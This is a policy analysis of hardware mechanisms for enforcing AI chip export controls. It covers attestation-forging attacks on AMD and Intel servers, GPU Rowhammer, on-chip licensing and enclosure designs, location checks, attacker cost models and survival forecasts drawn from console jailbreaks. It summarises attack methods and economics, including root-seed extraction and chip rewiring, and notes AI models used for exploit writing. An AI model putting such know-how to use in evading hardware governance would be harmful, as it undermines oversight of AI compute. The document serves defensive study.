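Chipmakers can block some physical attacks when the weakness is in software. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed a flaw that let someone with physical access run their own code on the processor's security module. AMD considered the flaw outside what it promises to protect against, but had already released updates for several generations of server chips. No comparable update has appeared for the interposer attacks, and Chuang and colleagues expected the method to remain usable for the foreseeable future.

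### Forging attestations without opening the case

Several attacks on AMD servers in 2026 needed no physical access, so they defeated protections AMD had actually promised. Two came from ETH Zurich. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, changed how a server's components send data to one another, so that the security module wrongly reported that it had set up the protections correctly. The attackers could then read and alter a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* traced the problem to a missing check in its firmware and offered updates. The second attack, *Mior*, exploited the same part of the system in another way and had the same results.

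The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reported in November 2026 that AMD's firmware for Mior was dated 12 August, but that AMD planned to give server makers the full package only in December. Server makers then have to turn it into updates for their own products, which owners have to install. A customer who checks attestations can refuse servers with old firmware, which forces the owner to update. CyberLink could likewise have refused outdated PCs but chose not to.

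AMD designed SEV-SNP so that such a refusal would be reliable even after a break. Each chip contains a secret root seed, *s*<sub>255</sub>, and calculates a chain of further secrets with a hash function *H*:

*s*<sub>*i*−1</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>)

In simplified form, firmware version *i* receives only the secret *s*<sub>*i*</sub> and signs attestations with a key made from it. Suppose version 6 fixes a flaw in version 5. An attacker who takes over version 5 learns *s*<sub>5</sub> and can calculate the secrets of earlier versions, but cannot run the hash function backwards to get *s*<sub>6</sub>, and so cannot pretend to have installed the fix. The key tree on Blu-ray discs uses one-way functions for a similar purpose.

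This protection fails if someone obtains the root seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from a server processor in AMD's Milan generation using software alone, and could then sign an attestation for any firmware version, including future ones. Other researchers had obtained the seeds of several AMD generations in 2021, but they had to open the server and glitch the chip's voltage. An operator could carry out the 2026 attack remotely.

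The first step of the new attack used a flaw in Milan's boot ROM that AMD had disclosed briefly in 2021 and cannot remove from chips it has sold. AMD told Shen and Qin that it saw no need to act because the attack depended on that flaw. This reply is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the hash chain, which is supposed to keep attestations trustworthy after an older version has failed. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Each chip has its own seed, so an attacker has to repeat the extraction on every chip they want to impersonate.

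### Memory corruption on graphics cards

Rowhammer is a way to change data in memory without writing to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows, and repeatedly reading some rows can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Researchers had known about the effect on ordinary computer memory since 2014, and in 2025 a team at the University of Toronto showed it on an Nvidia graphics card, the RTX A6000, in an attack called GPUHammer. Changing one bit in an AI model reduced its accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%.

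Attacks published in April 2026 went much further. GDDRHammer and GeForge, developed by independent teams, changed the tables that a card uses to find its data. A program running on the card could then read and write the main computer's memory and take control of the whole machine. Both attacks worked only when a hardware feature that restricts which parts of memory a card can reach was switched off. A third attack, GPUBreach, worked even with that feature on because it also exploited flaws in Nvidia's driver.

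The teams demonstrated these attacks on cards from 2020 and 2021 with GDDR6 memory. Nvidia's main AI chips use HBM instead, and the Toronto team saw no changed bits when it tested one of them, the A100, in 2025. Owners of professional cards can also switch on error correction, which repairs single changed bits but uses some memory and slows the card.

### Privacy or control?

Rowhammer on graphics cards is mainly a danger to companies that share a card among customers, because one customer could attack another or the host. It has little to do with licensing so far, because the owner of an AI chip already controls the host computer and nobody has shown that changing bits in a card's main memory can defeat a licence check in a separate security module.

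*SKYFALL*, an attack that AMD addressed with updates in 2026, also mostly concerns privacy. It lets the operator of an AMD server read fragments of protected data, which is serious for a hospital or a bank. A government that only wants to know whether a chip has a valid licence doesn't need the user's data to stay secret.

The distinction disappears if the data is a signing key. WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory, but they obtained the key behind every attestation from that machine. Along with DDRop, Fabricked, Mior and Shen and Qin's attack, they bear directly on any scheme in which a chip's owner has to prove something to a regulator, such as which programs the chip has run. StackWarp, another attack on AMD processors from January 2026, also bears on such schemes. The Hacker News reported that it lets the operator take over a running program inside a protected virtual machine. An attestation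 made when the machine started would still be genuine, but it would no longer describe what the machine was doing.

All of these attacks on attestation keys targeted Intel and AMD processors. They show that attestation by the surrounding server cannot be trusted when the server's owner is the attacker, and that a genuine report from an Nvidia chip can come from a chip other than the one being checked. They don't show how hard it would be to extract a key from an Nvidia chip.

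Physical attack is the normal case for export controls, because someone holding a smuggled chip doesn't have to get past any guards. It is a special case for cloud customers such as banks, which can reasonably rely on the guards at a large cloud company's data centre. Goodin quoted Daniel Genkin, who worked on TEE.fail, on how hard it is to tell whether a server is in "a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

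After TEE.fail, users responded by finding out where the servers were. Chuang and colleagues reported that several blockchain services were starting to accept only processors in known cloud data centres, or only individual processors on an approved list. The Secret Network, whose master key had now been exposed twice by attacks on SGX, limited itself to a list of trusted computers. A regulator could similarly license only chips in buildings it had inspected. This would work well against forged attestations from unknown machines, but it would rely on the inspectors as well as the chip.

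Chip makers can add physical protection when customers will pay for it. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported in November that AMD was adding protection to the back of the silicon in some of its chips, apparently its Versal range of configurable chips. Attackers usually aim lasers at the back of modern chips. The protection would not affect the interposer attacks, because they never touch the silicon.

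## How do AI chips differ from consoles and smart cards as targets?

An AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and some of the buyers excluded by export controls are backed by government laboratories. Both facts make it a more attractive target than a console or a smart card. But training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so a method that unlocks them one at a time is much less useful than it was to a console owner. How these differences balance out depends partly on where designers put the lock.

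### Licences in firmware

The quickest option is to add a licence check to the firmware that AI chips already run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes offline licensing, a version from the research institute RAND that cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Nvidia's H100 already has much of what this requires, including factory-installed keys, secure boot and attestation, but RAND noted that these features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

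The researcher James Petrie, who had also proposed an off-switch in firmware, acknowledged in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might defeat such a design at a single point. The Xbox One had a weakness of this kind, because two glitches in its boot ROM made every later check irrelevant.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's newer design spreads the lock across the chip in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as sending data left or right, and stops performing it without a licence:

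1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

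The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. The issuer also doesn't need to send a shut-off signal, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Because the block contains only a public key, an attacker who photographs it or measures its power use learns nothing secret.

A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, so Petrie allowed 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thought 40,000 would be too few once designers added glitch detectors and protection against side channels. This objection is fairly minor, because a block that stores no secret needs little protection against side channels, and blocks three times as large would take up only 1.5% of the chip.

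A more serious concern is that the blocks may not fail independently, because a voltage glitch disturbs the whole chip at once. Petrie's answer was to randomise the timing of each block's checks and add glitch detectors that reset the allowance. Raspberry Pi used random delays and glitch detectors in the RP2350, but Hextree still caused two faults in one start-up. Causing thousands of faults would be much harder, unless every block contained the same design mistake.

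All the blocks would also accept licences from anyone who stole the issuer's private key. Petrie suggested splitting the key among several organisations and using different keys for different batches of chips. His main design checks ECDSA signatures with a key fixed in the silicon, so a weakness like the one suspected in P-256 could let an attacker unlock every chip.

To guard against this, Petrie recommended mixing in blocks that use other algorithms, and some that use no cryptography. In one such design, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences, the owner has seen at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 to forge the next licence. At one guess a second, trying all 2<sup>25</sup> combinations would take about a year.

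These blocks store their secrets in antifuses. IOActive's method of reading antifuses destroys the chip, and that chip's secrets don't help unlock another. But a stolen attestation key remains useful after the original chip is destroyed.

### A guard processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed putting the controls in one heavily protected place. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and its memory, and inspect everything that went in or out. If sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its keys and could also blow fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor could enforce more complex rules than a simple licence, such as a limit on the total computation used to train a model.

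The proposal is meant to let rival governments verify each other's promises, so Petrie and colleagues wanted the whole design to be open to inspection and to resist attacks by states. They were confident that some version was feasible but wrote that early versions "may need to compromise on security". Ansari considered one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of separate blocks, but it creates a single point of failure. He found no published estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip.

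Attackers broke the software of IBM's 4758 security module but not its hardware. That is an encouraging precedent for the enclosure around an AI chip, but not for the processor inside. An AI chip is also harder to enclose than a bank's module, because it gives off hundreds of watts of heat and needs fast connections to other chips. If a false alarm triggered the fuses, for example in a cold aircraft hold, the owner would lose the chip as well as its keys.

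### Location checks

A location check reports where a chip is but does not stop it working. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply that takes two thousandths of a second must come from within 300 kilometres. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. A chip in Shanghai therefore can't pass for one beside a server in Singapore, unless someone has extracted its signing key and answers from Singapore on its behalf.

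Signals on real networks travel more slowly than light and take indirect routes. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell most countries apart. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

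CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concluded in September 2026 that timing checks, followed by physical inspections where results were suspicious, were the most feasible way to find smuggled chips. It predicted that this approach would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warned of "significant shortcomings" that had received too little attention. It recommended that an independent organisation run the servers used for the checks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

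Nvidia's existing tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips. It estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that Nvidia would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no start date for the tracking requirement.

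### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would legally require some form of tracking. It was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, had agreed the day before. Leaders could publish the text within days. At a hearing that day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China.

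The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman objects that owners who know when auditors are coming can move the evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits.

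The bill also states that it does not require a kill switch or a restriction on where a chip works, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund. If the final text keeps this wording, the law will not require any of the designs that disable a chip, and a chip that fails its location check will keep working.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing.

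### Advantages for the attacker

Microsoft's $600 target for the Xbox One made sense because customers could buy the games instead. A buyer excluded by export controls may have no legal way to get the same chips, so unlocking them could be worth more to that buyer than their list price. The main threat Petrie considered was a secret $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which could spend up to $100,000 on each one.

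Unlike console hackers, a government can place people inside the companies that design or manufacture the chips, and it may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. Petrie treated a government that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case than the one he mainly designed for.

Governments also have strong reasons to keep a successful attack secret. Console hackers usually publish, which lets the manufacturer respond, as Nintendo did within three weeks of the Switch 2 jailbreak. NDS's laboratory cracked NagraStar's card in 1997, and the details became public years later, mainly through lawsuits. A chip maker that doesn't know about a break cannot revoke the affected keys or fix the flaw in its next chip.

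### Advantages for the defender

A console hack succeeds if one console plays a copied game, but training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. If an attack made each unlocked chip fail once a year on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have about 27 failures a day. Training can tolerate some failures because the programs save their progress and can restart, but an attack that leaves chips unstable or needs constant attention from a technician would be impractical. Reliability is a smaller obstacle to running a finished model, which often takes only one server.

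Large clusters are also hard to hide. Ten thousand chips and their cooling can use more than ten megawatts, and Ansari suggested that regulators look for undeclared data centres in electricity records and infrared images. But power use alone does not distinguish AI from other heavy computing. Inspectors can count the chips at an approved site to check whether any are missing, but they can't enter a data centre in a country that refuses them. Developers are also learning to spread training across many sites. Ansari noted that start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections.

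Chip makers also have far fewer customers to watch than DirecTV had. Nvidia can make tracking a condition of sale, and a cloud company that breaks the rules risks losing its supply of new chips.

A manufacturer can also force customers to install updates. A guarantee processor could block any chip that had not been updated for, say, three months. The chip maker would have to be willing to enforce this. CyberLink was unwilling to cut off customers with outdated PCs, and a chip maker whose customers had spent billions would feel more pressure not to. Compulsory updates also do nothing to chips whose locks an attacker has already removed.

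### What unlocking a cluster would cost

The formula for the cost of an Xbox One modchip needs a third term for AI chips, because ruining an expensive chip is a significant loss. If the research costs *F*, the work on each of *N* chips costs *c*, and the attacker ruins a fraction *p* of chips worth *V* each, then

total cost = *F* + *N*(*c* + *pV*)

Suppose the research costs $20 million, the work costs $1,000 per chip, and the attacker ruins 5% of the chips, which are worth $30,000 each. The work and the losses then come to $2,500 per chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips costs $45 million, or $4,500 each, while unlocking 100 costs $20.25 million, or $202,500 each.

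A class break, such as finding a software flaw or obtaining the key that signs licences, removes the *N*(*c* + *pV*) term because unlocking another chip then costs the attacker almost nothing.

| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip, per-device attack | Cost per chip, class break |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $202,500 | $200,000 |
| 1,000 | $22,500 | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | $4,500 | $2,000 |
| 100,000 | $2,700 | $200 |

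With these figures, a per-device attack costs less per chip than the chip's price once the attacker unlocks about 730 chips. It would be too expensive for small groups, but not for the owner of a large cluster. For 100,000 chips, a class break would reduce the total cost of the attack from $270 million to $20 million.

The formula can also help a designer decide where to spend money. For a cluster of 10,000 chips, doubling the cost of the research adds only $2,000 per chip, while raising the share of ruined chips from 5% to 50% adds $13,500. With half the chips ruined, the total would be $180 million for 5,000 working chips, or $36,000 each, which is more than they are worth. A high price gives people a reason to attack a chip, but it also makes a lock that destroys the chip unusually effective, because a ruined chip is expensive to replace, while a smart-card pirate who ruined a card could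 simply order another.

### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari argued that "tamper-proof" means little until designers specify the attacker, and proposed three tiers:

| Tier | Attacker | Likely methods | What the defence has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
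| 2 | Well-funded groups in countries with weak enforcement | Glitching and power analysis on selected chips | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| 3 | Governments with specialist chip laboratories | Probing, rewiring with a focused ion beam (FIB), sabotage during design or manufacture | Ensure that an attack leaves evidence |

The boundary between tiers 2 and 3 is less clear than the table implies, because well-funded groups can hire commercial laboratories, as pay-TV pirates did.

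Ansari did not expect governments to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. He was more worried about sabotage during design or manufacture, which could put a hidden weakness into an entire production run. Petrie proposed taking apart and photographing a random sample. If saboteurs had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 each, the 300 chips would cost $9 million.

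No chip is certain to resist a government, so Ansari recommended tamper evidence as the standard for international agreements. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect when a country diverts nuclear material. A country could still break into its own AI chips, but inspectors might later find a damaged enclosure, an altered circuit or a chip missing from the register.

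Tamper evidence is a sensible goal for a treaty whose members have agreed to inspections, but it offers little protection against smuggling, because nobody will inspect a chip's enclosure in a secret data centre. Export controls would need either a lock that keeps working under attack or a way to find smuggled chips.

### Could someone rewire 10,000 chips?

Ansari's view that chip edits don't scale is disputed. Jonathan Happel, whose company sells tamper-resistant enclosures, estimated that changing one chip's circuits with an FIB machine would probably cost less than $1,000. He assumed about a day of preparation and less than an hour on a machine that rents for $100 to $350 an hour. Happel has a commercial interest in a low estimate, because chips that are easier to edit have more need of enclosures.

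Critics replied that the low price came from work on much simpler chips. IOActive had used an FIB machine to read the memory of a cheap microcontroller, not to rewire an AI chip, which has far smaller transistors and more than 15 layers of wiring. Petrie also thought the features of modern AI chips were too small for most FIB machines. Happel responded that the beams are fine enough, and that a more precise type costs three to five times as much. One critic thought it was impossible to edit more than 10,000 chips, but admitted to reasoning from general principles. Neither side had tested its estimate on an AI chip.

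The two sides also assumed different kinds of lock. If one edit is enough to unlock a chip, unlocking 10,000 chips worth $300 million would cost $10 million at Happel's price, which a government could afford. At an hour per chip, ten machines running continuously would finish in about six weeks, although the preparation would take roughly 40 person-years.

Petrie's design would require far more edits. With 10,000 security blocks on each chip, an attacker who had to disable most of them would need over 5,000 edits. Even at six minutes per edit and $100 an hour, the machine time would cost $50,000 per chip. If each edit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the chip, fewer than 1% of the chips would survive. Happel's estimate is a strong argument against relying on a single check, but a much weaker one against relying on thousands, provided that no shared wire or signal controls them all.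 He also considered rewiring to be the most advanced attack available, and expected that extracting a chip's authentication key would be easier.

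## How long would an AI chip mechanism survive?

Hackers publicly broke six of the eleven main consoles within two years of launch, and only two went five years without being broken. These figures are a starting point for a forecast about AI chips, but they need large adjustments because how long a mechanism survives depends on who is attacking and what counts as failure.

### The dated cases

The table lists products with usable dates. A plus sign means the product was still unbroken at the latest date for which there is evidence, which is December 2026 for the consoles and 2008 for DirecTV's card. Where sources give only a year, the time runs to the middle of that year. The Wii's time runs to its first drive modchips to match the Xbox 360, whose first break was also an attack on the disc drive.

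| Product | Months to first public break | Months to cheap copying (consoles only) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Under 1 | – |
| Xbox | 4 | 7 |
| BD+ | 5 | – |
| RP2350 | 5 | – |
| Xbox 360 | 6 | 6 |
| DirecTV H card | About 6 | – |
| Wii | 7 | 7 |
| Switch | 13 | 15 |
| Switch 2 | 16 | 18+ |
| HDCP | 16 | – |
| PlayStation 5 | 23 | 71 |
| DirecTV HU card | About 24 | – |
| PlayStation 2 | 26 | 26 |
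| PlayStation 4 | 31 | 55 |
| DirecTV F card | About 36 | – |
| PlayStation 3 | 45 | 45 |
| DirecTV fourth-generation card | 72+ | – |
| Xbox Series X and S | 73+ | 73+ |
| Xbox One | 148 | 157+ |
| Infineon chips with the EUCLEAK flaw | About 168 | – |

Averaging only the known break times would leave out the products that are still holding, and so make locks look weaker than they are. Steil had this problem in 2007, when the table in *Playstation 3 Hacking* could only list the PlayStation 3 as "not yet" hacked. Medical researchers face it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they use a method called the product-limit, or Kaplan–Meier, estimate. Each time a break occurs, the method multiplies the surviving share by

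1 − *d*/*n*

where *d* is the number of products broken at that age and *n* is the number still under observation and unbroken just before it. An unbroken product counts in *n* until its record ends, then drops out without lowering the estimate.

The next table applies the method to the consoles. The result is new arithmetic on the dates above, not a published estimate.

| Months since launch | Consoles at risk | Console broken | Factor | Share surviving |
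|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | Xbox | 10/11 | 91% |
| 6 | 10 | Xbox 360 | 9/10 | 82% |
| 7 | 9 | Wii | 8/9 | 73% |
| 13 | 8 | Switch | 7/8 | 64% |
| 16 | 7 | Switch 2 | 6/7 | 55% |
| 23 | 6 | PlayStation 5 | 5/6 | 45% |
| 26 | 5 | PlayStation 2 | 4/5 | 36% |
| 31 | 4 | PlayStation 4 | 3/4 | 27% |
| 45 | 3 | PlayStation 3 | 2/3 | 18% |
| 148 | 1 | Xbox One | 0/1 | 0% |

The median survival time is 23 months, when the share still unbroken first falls below half. The share ends at zero because the last console under observation has now been broken, which doesn't rule out a lock that lasts longer than the Xbox One's.

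Eleven consoles are a small sample. Even if each were an independent test, the 95% range for survival at two years would run from about 17% to 77%. The five consoles launched before 2010 survived a median of seven months and the six later ones a median of 23 months, which suggests that console security has improved.

### Moving the start and the finish

How long a control survives is evidence of its strength only if people are trying to break it. For two consoles, we can plausibly date the start of serious work. Hobbyists had more reason to attack the PlayStation 3 after Sony launched the slim model without Linux, 11 months before PSJailbreak. Gaasedelen started on the Xbox One in early 2024, about 26 months before he presented his attack. Serious work on the Switch 2 probably began around its launch. Hajhamid thought that Nintendo's bug bounty and the easily reached web browser had already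 drawn many people to look for flaws.

Failure could also be dated later, to when ordinary owners can play copied games cheaply. By that measure, the Xbox One, Xbox Series and Switch 2 have not failed. Unbroken consoles count in the estimate only for as long as they have been observed. Four of the 11 consoles had failed by 15 months, so the estimated share surviving is 7/11, or 64%. Observation of the Switch 2 ends at 18 months, so only six consoles remain when the PlayStation 2 fails at 26 months, and the estimated share falls to 7/11 × 5/6, or 53%.

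| Clock | Median | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to first public break | 23 months | 73% | 45% | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Same, with later starts for the PlayStation 3 and Xbox One | 16 months | 64% | 36% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Launch to cheap copying | 45 months | 73% | 64% | 53% | 42% | 32% |

The four-year figure ranges from 9% to 42%, depending on which clock is used. The second row best fits a government with its own laboratory, because it would start work immediately and would not need a cheap product. The third row better fits a company that wants to buy a ready-made way round the lock.

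The first break of a device can have little practical effect, as the PlayStation 5 shows. The 2022 jailbreak worked only on firmware 4.03, which Sony had already replaced, and gave owners little beyond a menu of debug settings, according to De Meo's *PlayStation 5 Has Been Jailbroken; Exploit Grants Access to Debug Settings*. After the console's boot ROM keys leaked, HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* described it as essentially cracked, but most owners could not jailbreak one for another nine months.

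The method also treats every break as permanent, although manufacturers can sometimes repair a lock. Nintendo closed the Switch 2 jailbreak 19 days after Hajhamid announced it. For owners who install updates, the lock was therefore broken for about 4% of the time between the console's release and the repair.

### Biases in the record

People remember and write about famous failures, which can bias the sample. The console figures partly avoid this bias because they include all the main home consoles since 2000 except Nintendo's GameCube and Wii U and Sega's older Dreamcast. But adding the GameCube, Nintendo DS and PlayStation Portable from Steil's table lowers the median from 23 months to 13, and five-year survival from 18% to 14%. The bias is worse among the other products in the first table, most of which are there because somebody broke them.

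Secret breaks bias the record the other way, making locks look stronger than they were. NDS's laboratory had extracted the code from NagraStar's card about three years before instructions for hacking the card appeared online in December 2000. Bug bounties also hide discoveries. At least two people had found Jordy's PlayStation 5 flaws before the public knew of them. States have more reason than hobbyists to keep a break secret, so this is the most serious bias in a forecast about states.

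The consoles are not independent tests either, because three companies made all eleven and attackers reuse what they learn. Hajhamid chose SmileBASIC partly because an earlier version had been used to hack Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld console. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reported that the researcher tihmstar practised on cheap desktop motherboards with the same chip as the PlayStation 5, because experiments on the console were expensive and risky. Attackers could likewise practise on a cheap consumer card if its manufacturer put the same security module in an expensive data-centre AI chip.

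### Does AI shorten the times?

AI systems sped up attacks on software in 2026. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could reverse-engineer programs without their source code and turn known flaws into working attacks. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic published its report. Because such models can work without source code, keeping a firmware lock's code private will no longer slow attackers much.

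The security company Calif had Claude write a complete attack on the kernel of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The prompts published in Calif's *MAD Bugs* start from FreeBSD's own security notice, which shows that a notice meant to help users can also help an attacker who reaches unpatched machines first. According to Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt*, this was, as far as the company knows, the first remote kernel attack in which AI both found the flaw and exploited it. Another entry describes how an employee used Claude to find and fix an unknown flaw in a reverse-engineering tool on his first day at work.

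The Switch 2 jailbreak still depended on a person to choose which part of the system to attack. Hajhamid ran several copies of Codex at once, with one working on the browser while another attacked SmileBASIC on an original Switch. When he asked a few copies to take over a more privileged part of the system, most chose the audio and local-network services, where people had found flaws before. Hajhamid looked at the file service instead, because it probably resembled the version on the original Switch and might help him decrypt other parts of the system, and the decisive flaw turned up there. Once the console was jailbroken, Codex took only a day to add new characters to *Mario Kart World*.

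AI helps less with physical attacks, because someone still has to prepare the chip and operate the equipment. But O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, observed that electron microscopes and focused ion beam (FIB) machines were getting cheaper, and that machine learning had helped side-channel attacks defeat established defences. Smaller chip features and extra layers of wiring hinder attackers, but they also make sabotage harder for inspectors to find.

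Nobody has measured how much AI changes the risk of a break. If AI doubled the risk at every age, the new survival figure would be the square of the old one. Four-year survival on the cheap-copying clock would fall from 42% to 18%, and two-year survival on the first-break clock from 45% to 21%. The increase could be smaller for new designs, because designers can use the same AI systems to look for mistakes before they manufacture a chip. This can't help chips already on sale if the flaw is in silicon. AI could also weaken the cryptography itself, which would affect both old and new designs.

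### Estimates for three kinds of mechanism

The next table gives the chance that a mechanism would still be working four years after launch. A mechanism fails if an attacker can run at least 1,000 chips against the rules for three months. For the inspected enclosure, the attacker must also avoid detection by the inspectors. One attacker comes from Ansari's commercial tier and the other from the government tier. The government attacker is a state that is trying to hide what it does, which O'Gara and colleagues call "covertly adversarial".

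| Mechanism | Commercial evader | State |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware lock on existing chips | 20% | 5% |
| Purpose-built mechanism on the chip | 60% | 25% |
| Inspected enclosure | 85% | 60% |

These figures are judgements that start from the console record, and a reasonable person could move most of them by 20 percentage points.

The firmware estimate for a commercial evader starts from the 42% on the cheap-copying clock and falls to about 20%, assuming AI doubles the risk. Attackers can also study existing chips for years before the lock is added. If the risk were constant, a 20% chance of lasting four years would mean a median life of about 21 months. The estimate for a state starts from the 9% on the second clock, and the lock's median life would be about 11 months.

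A purpose-built mechanism should have a higher figure because its designers can protect it against someone who holds the chip. The best comparisons are the Xbox One, DirecTV's fourth-generation card and Infineon's security chips, all of which lasted at least six years. The figure should not be much higher, because the RP2350 also had purpose-built defences and outside researchers defeated it within five months. The 60% therefore assumes a year of public testing and a corrected version before the chips go on sale. Without that, 35% would be more reasonable. The figure for a state attacker is lower because a stolen signing key or a shared design mistake would give the state a class break.

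The enclosure scores best mainly because of the inspectors. IBM's 4758 is an encouraging precedent for the hardware, but nobody has tested large numbers of enclosures for AI chips. The 60% estimate for a state is also conditional on the state continuing to let the inspectors in.

A state that openly broke an agreement would not need to avoid detection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that such a state might assign thousands of experts to find a flaw, then use the resulting attack on all its chips. The enclosure would then be only a physical barrier, and its chance of lasting four years is probably no better than the 25% for a purpose-built mechanism. The record contains no case of a state unlocking thousands of chips, so the estimates in the column for states are less reliable than those for companies.

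A precise forecast can be badly wrong even when it comes from someone who knows the industry, as the ten-year prediction for BD+ showed.

### Published estimates

Researchers have mostly estimated how long these mechanisms would take to build, not how long they would last.

| Source | Mechanism | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Tamper-proof chips | 1 to 5 years to develop |
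| Ansari | Metering built into the chip | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to deploy widely |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Retrofitted tamper-evident hardware | 3 to 8 years to develop and deploy |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Fully tamper-proof chips | 6 to 12 years to develop and deploy |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as medium. Ansari took his figures from earlier work by CNAS researchers and noted that no working prototype of on-chip metering existed. The forecasts in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* also start from a CNAS estimate that tamper-proof hardware would take four to eight years to develop, and subtract about a year for progress since 2024. The three sources are therefore less independent than the table suggests.

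*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* also gives a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, although its author was uncomfortable putting exact probabilities on such events.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) come closest to a published survival estimate, though they give no number. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they drew on 18 expert interviews and concluded that states could probably get around both on-chip features and separate monitoring devices until research made substantial progress. They warned that insecure chips might have to be replaced. Their judgement fits the low figures for states in the first two rows of the forecast table. They were more hopeful about combining several independent methods, including whistleblowers and intelligence work.

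CNAS (2024) also made a limited case for firmware locks, recommending them as an extra precaution for chips already going to places with a high risk of smuggling. It suggested tamper-evident chips as the next step. That order matches the forecasts, in which the firmware lock has a poor chance of lasting four years even against a company.

### Does the lock have to outlast the chip?

A mechanism only has to work while the chip is worth using. Petrie designed his security blocks for about five years of licences, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that major data centres would take three to five years to replace their computing capacity. Nvidia releases a new data-centre architecture every one to two years, so a chip can lose much of its advantage before its owner retires it.

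A lock that fails early can still cover part of this period. During their first 60 months, the eleven consoles went an average of 26 months before a public break and about 36 months before cheap copying. If locks on AI chips held up equally well, they would cover between 44% and 59% of a five-year life, including the early years when the chips are most valuable.

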